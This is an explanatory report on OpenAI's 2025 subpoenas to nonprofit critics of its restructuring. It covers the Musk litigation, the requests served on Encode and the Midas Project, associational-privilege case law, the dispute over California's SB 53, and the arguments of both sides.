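# OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas of nonprofit critics and their effect on AI safety advocates

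## The restructuring, the Musk lawsuit and the California bill

Between the summer and early October of 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to change its corporate structure. It sent them as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor. The subpoenas became widely known on 10 October, when Nathan Calvin, general counsel of a small policy group called Encode, accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. OpenAI replied that subpoenas are a standard part of litigation.

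US procedure makes subpoenas easy to send. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant documents and testimony, a party's lawyers can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. They can also send one to a non-party, meaning a person or organisation on neither side of the case. OpenAI's subpoenas caused a dispute because of who received them. By August 2025 OpenAI had a stake in the fights over its own restructuring, Musk's claims and a California bill on AI safety, and Encode had taken part in all three.

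### The restructuring and its critics

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founding certificate irrevocably dedicated the organisation's property to its charitable purpose and barred any private person from profiting from its income or assets.

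Donations could not pay for the computing power the research turned out to need, so in 2019 the board created a for-profit arm. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed cap, everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the whole enterprise. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to replace this arrangement. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has ordinary shares and whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said it wanted the change because its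 competitors could all offer conventional shares and because investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that let them escape some commitments, or take money back with interest, if the company did not simplify its structure.

A charity has no shareholders to sue on its behalf, so the law gives that job to state attorneys general. The two involved in OpenAI's restructuring were Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its main office and built up its assets. Either could sue to stop the plan, and the critics directed their campaigns at both.

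More than fifty California foundations, unions and community groups signed the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which went to Bonta on 9 April. Bonta was already examining the plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The petitioners wanted him to investigate and sue in order to halt the restructuring while he dealt with the alleged abuses, account for the full value of the charitable assets, and move those assets to one or more independent nonprofits. Their model was the conversion of nonprofit health providers into companies in the 1990s, when regulators made the providers fund independent foundations with the proceeds. The coalition put the sum at stake at up to $300 billion in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

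A second group cared more about who would control OpenAI than about the money. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general from former OpenAI employees, law professors and three Nobel laureates, argued that no sale price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. It compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The letter argued that an attorney general could enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the public. In a public benefit corporation, it said, only shareholders could sue over how the directors balanced profit against the public benefit, and shareholders have every reason to favour profit. The signatories asked Bonta and Jennings to put thirteen questions to OpenAI and to stop the restructuring in its planned form. Calvin and a colleague, Sunny Gandhi, signed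 for Encode.

OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. Ten days later, its lawyers answered the petition in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They told Bonta that no "conversion" was under way, that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and could remove them at any time, and that the petitioners' legal claims rested on factual misconceptions. The response described the May plan fairly but was less fair to the petitioners, who had written in April about the December plan, under which the corporation was to "run and control" the business. The organisers of the open letter wrote in May that the new proposal "might be a step in the right direction" and asked for details (*Not for Private Gain*, 2025).

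OpenAI had already connected its critics with Musk in the same reply to Bonta. Its lawyers wrote that powerful detractors, including Musk, had "sponsored a false narrative" about the company for commercial gain, and that the petitioners' positions echoed those of competitors. They offered no evidence that any petitioner was working with Musk, and they said they valued the petitioners' voice. Musk and the petitioners did both argue that OpenAI's assets were subject to a charitable trust, and the petitioners had cited Musk's offer to buy those assets. But they could have reached the same legal theory independently by reading the same founding documents.

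The campaign continued through the summer. In June the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and the Tech Oversight Project published The OpenAI Files, an online collection of material on the company's governance and leadership. In August the Midas Project organised an open letter at openai-transparency.org, which called on OpenAI to say publicly what would happen to the nonprofit's control, the profit caps and the company's legal duty to its mission. OpenAI had not finished restructuring when it sent the subpoenas. It completed the process on 28 October, after making concessions to both attorneys general.

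### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI says he left because his co-founders would not give him control of a planned for-profit company or merge the lab into Tesla. In 2023 he founded a rival AI developer, xAI. He first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, the day before a hearing, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman of winning his support for a nonprofit with promises about AI safety, then breaking them through the partnership with Microsoft and the turn to profit. His legal claims included fraud, antitrust violations and racketeering. The claim closest to the nonprofits' concerns was breach of charitable trust, the theory that OpenAI had an enforceable duty to use Musk's donations for its founding purpose.

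In November 2024 Musk asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block the restructuring while the case was under way. Encode filed an amicus brief (a non-party's submission to the court) supporting some of his arguments. The judge refused the request on 4 March 2025. She wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but she offered an early trial on that question because of the public interest. Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Attorney General Bonta's office in April declined to join the lawsuit because it did not see how Musk's action served the public interest.

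On 10 February 2025, while the judge was still considering her decision, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets on behalf of xAI and a group of investors. He also gave the letter to the *Wall Street Journal*. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Even a failed bid could hurt OpenAI, because the restructuring might require a valuation of the nonprofit's stake and Musk had publicly named a price for its assets.

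On 9 April, the day the San Francisco Foundation's coalition filed its petition, OpenAI filed two counterclaims against Musk and xAI in Musk's lawsuit. One alleged unfair and fraudulent business practices under California's unfair competition law, and the other alleged interference with OpenAI's relations with investors, employees and customers. Both were based on the February bid, which OpenAI called a sham because the letter included no evidence of financing and one investor had admitted on television to doing very little work on it.

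OpenAI described the bid as part of a "campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation" that it said Musk had waged since 2023. It said the campaign also included his support for a six-month moratorium on training more powerful AI models, a demand for corporate records, attacks posted on his social network X, the withdrawn state lawsuit, and letters urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to act against the company.

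Musk asked the court to dismiss or postpone the counterclaims. On 12 August 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused, finding OpenAI's allegations legally sufficient to proceed (Sophia, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*). She did not decide whether the allegations were true, only that they would support a claim if they were. She reasoned that the litigation privilege did not cover Musk's promotion of the bid in the media because it was too far removed from courtroom advocacy, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). She also dismissed Musk's racketeering claims, and the case headed for a jury trial in spring 2026.

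The counterclaims mattered to the nonprofits because parties to a lawsuit can seek information relevant to any party's claims or defences. Once OpenAI had accused Musk of running a campaign against it, it could argue that it was entitled to learn who had helped him. In its filing, OpenAI named several of the investors behind the bid but said others "remain unidentified". It also treated Musk's letters to the attorneys general as part of the harassment, and several nonprofits had been writing to the same two officials about the same restructuring. If Musk had paid for or directed any of that work, OpenAI could present it as part of the campaign.

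However, OpenAI did not accuse any nonprofit critic of taking part in Musk's campaign anywhere in the 127 paragraphs of its counterclaims. It was also not suing over the wider campaign, which it cited chiefly to show Musk's motive and to persuade the court that he would do something similar again unless a judge forbade it. Questions to a nonprofit about Musk's money or the bid relate closely to those allegations, but questions about its other work are harder to connect to them. Encode's most important other work in August 2025 was on a bill in the California legislature.

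### SB 53

Senate Bill 53 was Democratic state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate AI, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter SB 1047 in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency from AI developers. SB 53 turned several of their recommendations into law, and the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States.

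The heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for instance, or by escaping its developer's control. Developers must release a transparency report summarising their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

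Every developer above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and to the relevant authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Fines for large developers run up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models.

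The bill's timetable matters to Calvin's accusation because lobbying could still change the wording in August. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 on 28 May, before it contained the transparency rules, and Wiener announced the expanded bill on 9 July. Over the next two months legislators narrowed it to meet objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the provisions they removed: independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million, whistleblower protection for contractors, and public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models. The last major amendments came on 5 September. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

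The bill had three official sponsors, outside groups that formally back and promote a bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The director of Economic Security California had also spoken for the coalition behind the April petition, so Encode was not the only link between the bill and the restructuring fight. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, registered its support. Technology trade associations and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill or asked for amendments. The committee's list does not include OpenAI among the supporters or opponents, though the company had sent Newsom its own requests in a letter.

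### Encode and the Midas Project

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at 15, and was still in college when the subpoenas arrived. The organisation had three full-time employees (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, described OpenAI as "a half a trillion dollar company". Encode works on AI legislation, and in less than a year it had filed its brief in Musk's case, signed the letter to the attorneys general and co-sponsored SB 53. Calvin says that Musk does not fund Encode. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, countered that Encode had not fully disclosed its funders.

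The Midas Project is smaller still. Its founder, Tyler Johnston of Oklahoma, was its only full-time employee. Johnston wrote that if he had been asked whether Musk paid for his work, he would have answered "man I wish". The group monitors AI companies and publicises its findings, and its main work on OpenAI concerned the restructuring. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists it as a supporter of the bill as of 9 September, though not as a sponsor.

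## What the subpoenas demanded and what the court allowed

OpenAI served Calvin and Johnston in August 2025, about seven weeks before the subpoenas became widely known. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell most of the story, because he did not want to distract from the bill. At least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by 15 October, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (2025) gave the same count as of 20 October.

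| Recipient | Date served | Filing in Musk's case | Tie to Musk | Bill named in the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | August 2025 | Amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments | None, according to Calvin | SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | 19 August 2025 | No amicus brief | None, according to Johnston | None |
| San Francisco Foundation | Not known | None known | None; the foundation says it told OpenAI so months earlier | None known |
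| Ekō | Not known | No amicus brief | None known | None known |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2 October 2025; its president, Max Tegmark, in August | None known | Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 | None known |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Not known | No amicus brief | None known | SB 1047 and AB 501 |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

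OpenAI had a more concrete reason to question FLI than to question the other nonprofits. FLI took Musk's donation and also organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month moratorium. OpenAI cites that call for a moratorium in its counterclaims as part of Musk's campaign.

Most of the other groups were linked by their campaigns over the restructuring rather than by the lawsuit. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and litigator who had worked with several of them, pointed out that the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had filed no amicus brief. All three had campaigned over the restructuring, as had Encode. The blogger thezvi reprints Page's comments and the main statements from both sides in *OpenAI #15*.

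### How the subpoenas arrived

A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena for Calvin personally to his home on a Tuesday evening, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Field reports that Calvin was so surprised that he bumped fists with the deputy and told him to have a good night. OpenAI served a separate subpoena on Encode.

Kwon later said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Federal rules allow any adult who is not a party to the case to deliver a subpoena. If Kwon's account is right, the deputy was working a private job, and his presence did not mean that a court or the police had endorsed the demand.

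Johnston was travelling in California on 19 August when his roommate in Oklahoma messaged him that a man was knocking on their door with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a process server from an Oklahoma firm, Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the Midas Project.

### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon responded to Calvin's accusation by publishing the part of the subpoena that listed the documents OpenAI wanted, and thezvi transcribed it. The list has nine numbered demands, called requests for production. The phrase "You or ENCODE" suggests that the list comes from the subpoena to Calvin himself.

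Six of the requests concern Musk, people or organisations that OpenAI grouped with him, or a bid for the company:

- No. 1 covers any part that Musk, his companies or people acting for them played in founding Encode.
- No. 2 covers any involvement by Musk, FLI, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in Encode's advocacy, lobbying and public statements about OpenAI or the lawsuit.
- No. 3 covers all communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit.
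- No. 4 covers donations, grants, loans and investments from Musk, whether direct or indirect, including any that he only considered.
- No. 8 covers any involvement by Musk in the open letter at openai-transparency.org.
- No. 9 covers the February 2025 offer and any other actual or potential bid for OpenAI or its assets.

Even some of these requests go beyond Musk. Request no. 3 would cover an ordinary email about OpenAI between staff at Encode and FLI, which both work on AI risk, even if Musk had nothing to do with it. OpenAI included Meta because it had learned that Musk discussed his bid with Zuckerberg.

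The remaining three requests do not depend on any connection to Musk. In request no. 5, OpenAI asked for documents "sufficient to show" all of Encode's funding sources, including the name of every contributor and the amount and date of each contribution. Under that wording, a single list might be enough, but it would identify every donor.

Request No. 6 covers all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to them. Encode had signed the open letter to the attorneys general and filed its brief on that subject, so the request would have covered its drafts and correspondence for both. OpenAI already had its own governance records, but it could get Encode's side of the argument, including whom Encode had been talking to, only from Encode.

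Request No. 7 covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". It mentions coordination with Musk only as an example, after the word "including", so it is not limited to documents involving him. Calvin said OpenAI was asking for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. An earlier article in the *San Francisco Standard* had described only questions about Musk and Zuckerberg, and Calvin had answered those by saying that no such documents existed. The SB 53 request made the October story considerably worse for OpenAI.

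Johnston's subpoena does not mention SB 53, as Kwon pointed out when he published it. It includes the demands for all funding sources and all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure, and also seeks documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of those conversations were confidential. According to Field, The OpenAI Files drew on private discussions with former OpenAI employees, and the Midas Project also held private information about people who had signed its open letter.

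The San Francisco Foundation said it was also asked a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, then for everything it had on OpenAI's structure and governance. LASST's subpoena, like Encode's, covered legislation, but the bills were AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion, and the vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI's lawyers therefore seem to have tailored the requests about legislation to each group's work. That makes it harder to dismiss request no. 7 as boilerplate. It also means that the absence of SB 53 from Johnston's subpoena proves less, since the Midas Project supported the bill but did not sponsor it.

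### What a subpoena can compel

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 45 governs subpoenas, and *Rule 45. Subpoena*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, gives its text with the official notes. The lawyer who issues a subpoena for documents must send a copy to the other parties before serving it, so Musk's lawyers should have seen these demands before the nonprofits did. The documents must be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, as in discovery between the parties. The lawyers must also take reasonable steps to avoid putting undue burden or expense on the recipient, and a court can make them pay the recipient's legal fees if they don't.

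A recipient who thinks a demand for documents goes too far can send the lawyers a written objection within 14 days, or by the compliance deadline if that comes sooner. It can then withhold the disputed documents unless the side that issued the subpoena gets a court order for them. That side must ask a court in the district where the recipient would have to comply. For Johnston that would ordinarily have meant Oklahoma, although the local court could transfer the dispute to the one hearing Musk's case. Any order must protect a non-party from significant expense.

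The recipient can also ask a court to quash (cancel) or narrow the subpoena. The court must do so if complying would impose an undue burden or reveal privileged material to which no exception applies. Ignoring a subpoena is riskier, because a court can punish that as contempt.

In the same lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June 2025 for documents about Musk's takeover bid, Meta objected in July, and OpenAI asked for a court order in August, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid* (2025). Meta argued that it could have no evidence of coordination because it had not joined the bid, and that OpenAI should get any relevant documents from those who had (Fortune, 2025).

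### Associational privilege

Nonprofits can also invoke associational privilege, a defence Meta did not need. This First Amendment privilege protects against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors and internal communications. It goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership lists. The court reasoned that exposing members could restrain their freedom of association as effectively as more direct government action. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule requiring charities to disclose their major donors to the state. Such a rule must be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it, and the court found that California's was not narrowly tailored.

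In both cases a state wanted the information. *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) is closer to OpenAI's subpoenas because the demand came from private litigants. Couples challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage wanted internal documents from the campaign that had put the ban on the ballot. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the court hearing Musk's case, held that the privilege applied. Once a group plausibly shows that disclosure would chill its activity, the other side must show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is carefully tailored. The ruling protected communications among the core group planning the campaign, but not messages to the outside world.

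The closest parallel to OpenAI's demand for a full list of funders is a demand made by X Corp., the Musk company that runs the social network X. X Corp. sued the watchdog Media Matters in 2023 over a report that advertisements on X had appeared beside neo-Nazi and antisemitic posts. It demanded the identity and residence of every Media Matters donor, and the amount, time and place of each donation. A Texas judge ordered Media Matters to comply, finding that it had given up any privilege by failing to search for and log the documents.

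In *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024), a Fifth Circuit panel suspended that order. The judges doubted that X needed the name of every donor, "big or small", to prove its case. They also thought disclosure could expose donors to harassment, noting that Musk had publicly promised to pursue anyone who funded the group. They relied on the ordinary rule that discovery must be proportional and did not decide the First Amendment question. They observed that *Bonta* concerned action by a state, while this order made one private party give information to another, but acknowledged that *Perry* had applied the privilege between private parties. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, argued in a brief supporting Media Matters that the privilege applied, but that X's requests failed even without it.

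At a hearing in April 2025, X's lawyer argued that the donor list was relevant because large donations from people hostile to X or Musk would help prove that Media Matters had lied deliberately. The lawyer for Media Matters asked how a $50 donor from three years earlier could matter to a case about two articles, according to Courthouse News' *Fifth Circuit considers Musk's pursuit of nonprofit donor list* (2025). The appeal is still undecided. In August 2026, Judge Graves kept it on hold while the Texas court reconsidered where the case should be heard (*In re Media Matters for America*, 2026).

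The Supreme Court strengthened donor privacy again on 29 April 2026, after the dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the justices unanimously held that the subpoena had already injured First Choice, although no court had enforced it, because it would deter people from associating with the group. First Choice could therefore challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026).

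The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) helps Encode's side of the argument, since the Court accepted that a demand for donors' names can do harm even if the group never hands them over. However, the subpoena in that case came from a state official, not a company defending a lawsuit. The justices also decided only that First Choice could bring its challenge, and they returned the case to a lower court for further proceedings.

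### How three of the requests would probably have fared

The request about Musk's money (no. 4) is the easiest to defend. Payments from Musk to a group that opposed the restructuring could be evidence of the campaign OpenAI alleged. Encode would have had to check its records only for Musk and entities connected to him, and according to Calvin, it had nothing to produce. Encode could have argued that OpenAI should ask Musk, who was a party and had to answer discovery requests anyway. But OpenAI had some reason to want a second source, and a judge would probably have let the request stand.

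OpenAI's best argument for demanding the list of all funders (no. 5) is that Musk could have hidden a donation behind an intermediary, in which case Encode might not know the money was his. But the same reasoning would justify demanding any critic's complete donor list, and OpenAI had offered no evidence of a hidden donation. Its request was milder than X's because it did not cover donors' addresses. However, Media Matters was a defendant accused of deliberate lies, while OpenAI had made no legal claim against Encode. The Fifth Circuit's ruling does not bind a court in California, but *Perry* sets a stricter test than the one X failed. A judge would probably have refused the request or narrowed it, for example to the funding behind Encode's work on OpenAI.

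The request about SB 53 (no. 7) was the weakest. OpenAI's counterclaims were about Musk's bid, and OpenAI filed them three months before Wiener added the transparency rules to the bill. Encode's emails about those rules could not show whether the bid was a sham. As one of the bill's sponsors, Encode would also have had to search months of work, including much campaign planning of the kind *Perry* protects. Calvin's messages to legislators might fall outside the privilege, because legislators were not part of the group planning the campaign, but he could still have objected that the messages were irrelevant. Only the part of the request about Musk's involvement in the bill had a plausible connection to the case, and OpenAI could have asked about that alone.

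### Encode's objection and the August order

Encode sent OpenAI a written objection explaining why it would not provide its private communications. "They never replied", Calvin wrote. Kwon said the lawyers' exchanges had been civil and professional, and that Encode's counsel had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests. Neither man mentioned OpenAI asking a judge to enforce the subpoena, the step it had taken against Meta. According to Field, Johnston also avoided handing over everything OpenAI had demanded.

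OpenAI's request for Meta's documents did reach a judge. Musk's lawyers told the court that he and xAI had already given OpenAI documents about the bid, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case (Malay Mail, 2025). On 29 August a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial disputes, blocked further discovery on the bid. Questions about the bid and any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg would have to wait, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The court had previously allowed OpenAI to pursue the subject but reconsidered after seeing how much discovery the company was "attempting to drive through this opening".

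Calvin fairly described this as criticism of OpenAI's conduct in discovery "more broadly", but thezvi went too far in presenting it as a rebuke for the questions OpenAI had asked Encode. The order concerned Musk's bid and Meta's role in it. Parts of Encode's subpoena overlapped with the order (no. 9 was about the bid, and nos. 2 and 3 covered Meta and Zuckerberg), and OpenAI would have had difficulty enforcing those parts while the order stood. But the order did not settle whether OpenAI could demand a nonprofit's donor list or its emails about a bill.

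No court is known to have ruled on any of the subpoenas to the nonprofits. OpenAI served FLI on 2 October, nearly five weeks after the magistrate judge's order. Later that month Kwon said that discovery had closed and that Encode had not answered most of OpenAI's questions.

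## The charge of intimidation, OpenAI's defence and dissent among its staff

The *San Francisco Standard* reported on the subpoenas in September 2025, a few weeks before Calvin's accusation. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, told the newspaper that the critics continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She wanted to know who had funded the groups and whether those funders held stakes in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

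O'Leary's point was politically reasonable, because the public has good reason to want to know if a rival is paying for a campaign against a company. But her argument would apply to any rival, and OpenAI's counterclaims were only against Musk and xAI. OpenAI could publicly call on its critics to name their funders without a lawsuit, but it needed a connection to the case to force them to do so.

OpenAI had very little basis for at least one of the links to Musk that it suspected. The chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The homeowners, an elderly couple, told the *Standard* that they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street. The groups OpenAI had targeted denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

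### The accusations of 10 October

Calvin wrote in his thread on X that OpenAI could send a subpoena to Encode's corporate address asking about its funders and its contacts with Musk, and had done so. If the company had stopped there, he added, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". He objected to the subpoena that arrived at his home, which demanded his communications about SB 53 while legislators were still debating the bill. He concluded that OpenAI was using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind all of them.

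Calvin also accused the company of misdescribing its lobbying. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had recently written on LinkedIn that OpenAI "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin told Goldman that this post was one of his reasons for speaking out. But he also said in the thread that he used OpenAI's products, praised its safety research and wrote that many of its employees wanted it to be a force for good.

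Johnston posted his own thread in response. His case was in one way stronger than Calvin's, because neither he nor the Midas Project had taken any part in Musk's lawsuit. He speculated that OpenAI might have wanted to find out whom it needed to "buy off", or to bury his group in paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general decided on the restructuring, but he had no inside evidence for either motive. He also noted that OpenAI had boasted of holding "listening sessions" with civil society about the restructuring, then sent legal demands about an open letter that many of the same organisations had signed.

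Johnston told Field that if OpenAI's only worry was Musk's money, it could have looked up the Midas Project's tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year. He said any funding from Musk would have to be very small.

### Kwon's defence

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered Calvin on the same day and later replied to questions about Johnston. thezvi reproduces both posts.

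Kwon's main justification was that Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit. He wrote that it was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, and that a safety organisation siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) had already given its reasons. It supported only the part of Musk's request that sought to stop the restructuring, arguing that directors of a public benefit corporation owe no legal duty to the public, and that control over AGI is a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. Encode made much the same argument a few months later when it signed the open letter to the attorneys general. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied to Kwon that most of the AI safety community was sceptical of the restructuring. A group with that view had a reason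 to file whether or not Musk was paying it.

Page, the litigator and former OpenAI employee, objected that filing an amicus brief does not make an organisation a party. Nonprofits file such briefs all the time, he wrote, and it is "HIGHLY unusual to subpoena them". Delaware's attorney general had filed one in the same case, and Page joked that she would soon receive a subpoena too. The brief made no legal difference, because OpenAI could subpoena any non-party that held relevant documents. Nor did it explain the subpoenas to the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST, which had filed nothing. Kwon said those groups had run campaigns "backing his opposition to OpenAI's restructure", a broader reason that would apply to anyone who campaigned against the restructuring.

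Kwon's claim that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding was better supported. Page replied, misleadingly, that OpenAI only had to read the amicus brief, "which INCLUDES funding information". Encode had stated that nobody except itself and its lawyers had contributed money intended to pay for the brief, but it did not say who paid for its staff or its other work.

Some of that information was public elsewhere. On 1 February 2025, six months before the subpoenas, Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) disclosed a $250,000 FLI grant for Encode's general support. By August 2026, Encode's *Donate* page named seven institutional funders, including FLI, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation. Encode says there that it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. It accepts donations from those companies' rank-and-file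 employees and does not name individual donors.

The FLI grant is the closest thing to a financial link between Musk and Encode. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) records that Musk gave FLI the money in January 2015 to run a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. Encode was founded five years later. FLI has since received more than 1,800 donations, and its largest donor "by far" is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, according to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. FLI also says it takes no money from companies trying to build AGI, including Musk's. None of this contradicts Calvin's statement that Musk does not fund Encode. Musk's donation to FLI did make it reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether he had directed or paid for FLI's grant to Encode, but not to demand the name of every other contributor.

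Kwon also called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". thezvi agreed that subpoenas are routine but thought the scope of these was not, and the lawyers who commented publicly also focused on their breadth. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the approach might suit litigation between "behemoths" but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits, which would have to pay for extensive searches or pay lawyers to fight the demand. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover the legal fees.

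Grimmelmann found it "really hard" to see how Musk's possible funding of nonprofits mattered to the lawsuit at all. Page, though a critic of the restructuring, accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a right to evidence about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were well-founded and narrowly tailored. On relevance, Page's view fits the case better, since the judge had already allowed those counterclaims to proceed. But Page thought OpenAI had met neither condition. Its only apparent ground for suspecting the groups was that they opposed the restructuring, and all of the groups he listed had publicly criticised Musk.

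When people pointed to the demand for "all" documents about SB 53, Kwon said this was standard language that lawyers on each side then negotiate down. Lawyers do often start with broad requests, but even without the word "all", this one would have been about the bill rather than about Musk. OpenAI's lawyers could also write narrower demands, since they asked only for documents "sufficient to show" Encode's funders. And there seems to have been little negotiation, since Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection.

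Kwon wrote that if Encode had no relevant information, it could simply have said so. Encode could have given that answer to the questions about Musk, but not to those about SB 53, because it was a sponsor of the bill.

Kwon and Calvin disagree about whether the deputy's visit should have been a surprise, and there is no public record of the phone call that Kwon says came first. OpenAI's decision to subpoena Calvin personally, as well as his employer, matters more. It did the same to Johnston and to Tegmark, FLI's president, so it had not singled Calvin out. A lawyer might subpoena individuals to reach messages on their private phones and accounts, but those individuals then have to answer a large company's legal demand.

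### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Kwon said that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only "provided comments for harmonization with other standards". Lehane had made the company's requests in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, the same month that OpenAI served Calvin. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, but it attracted more attention in September, when a former AI policy researcher shared it on X.

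Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI models, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He did not name SB 53 or any other bill. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code. It had also committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, on evaluations of its models' national security capabilities. OpenAI could therefore expect to qualify under either condition.

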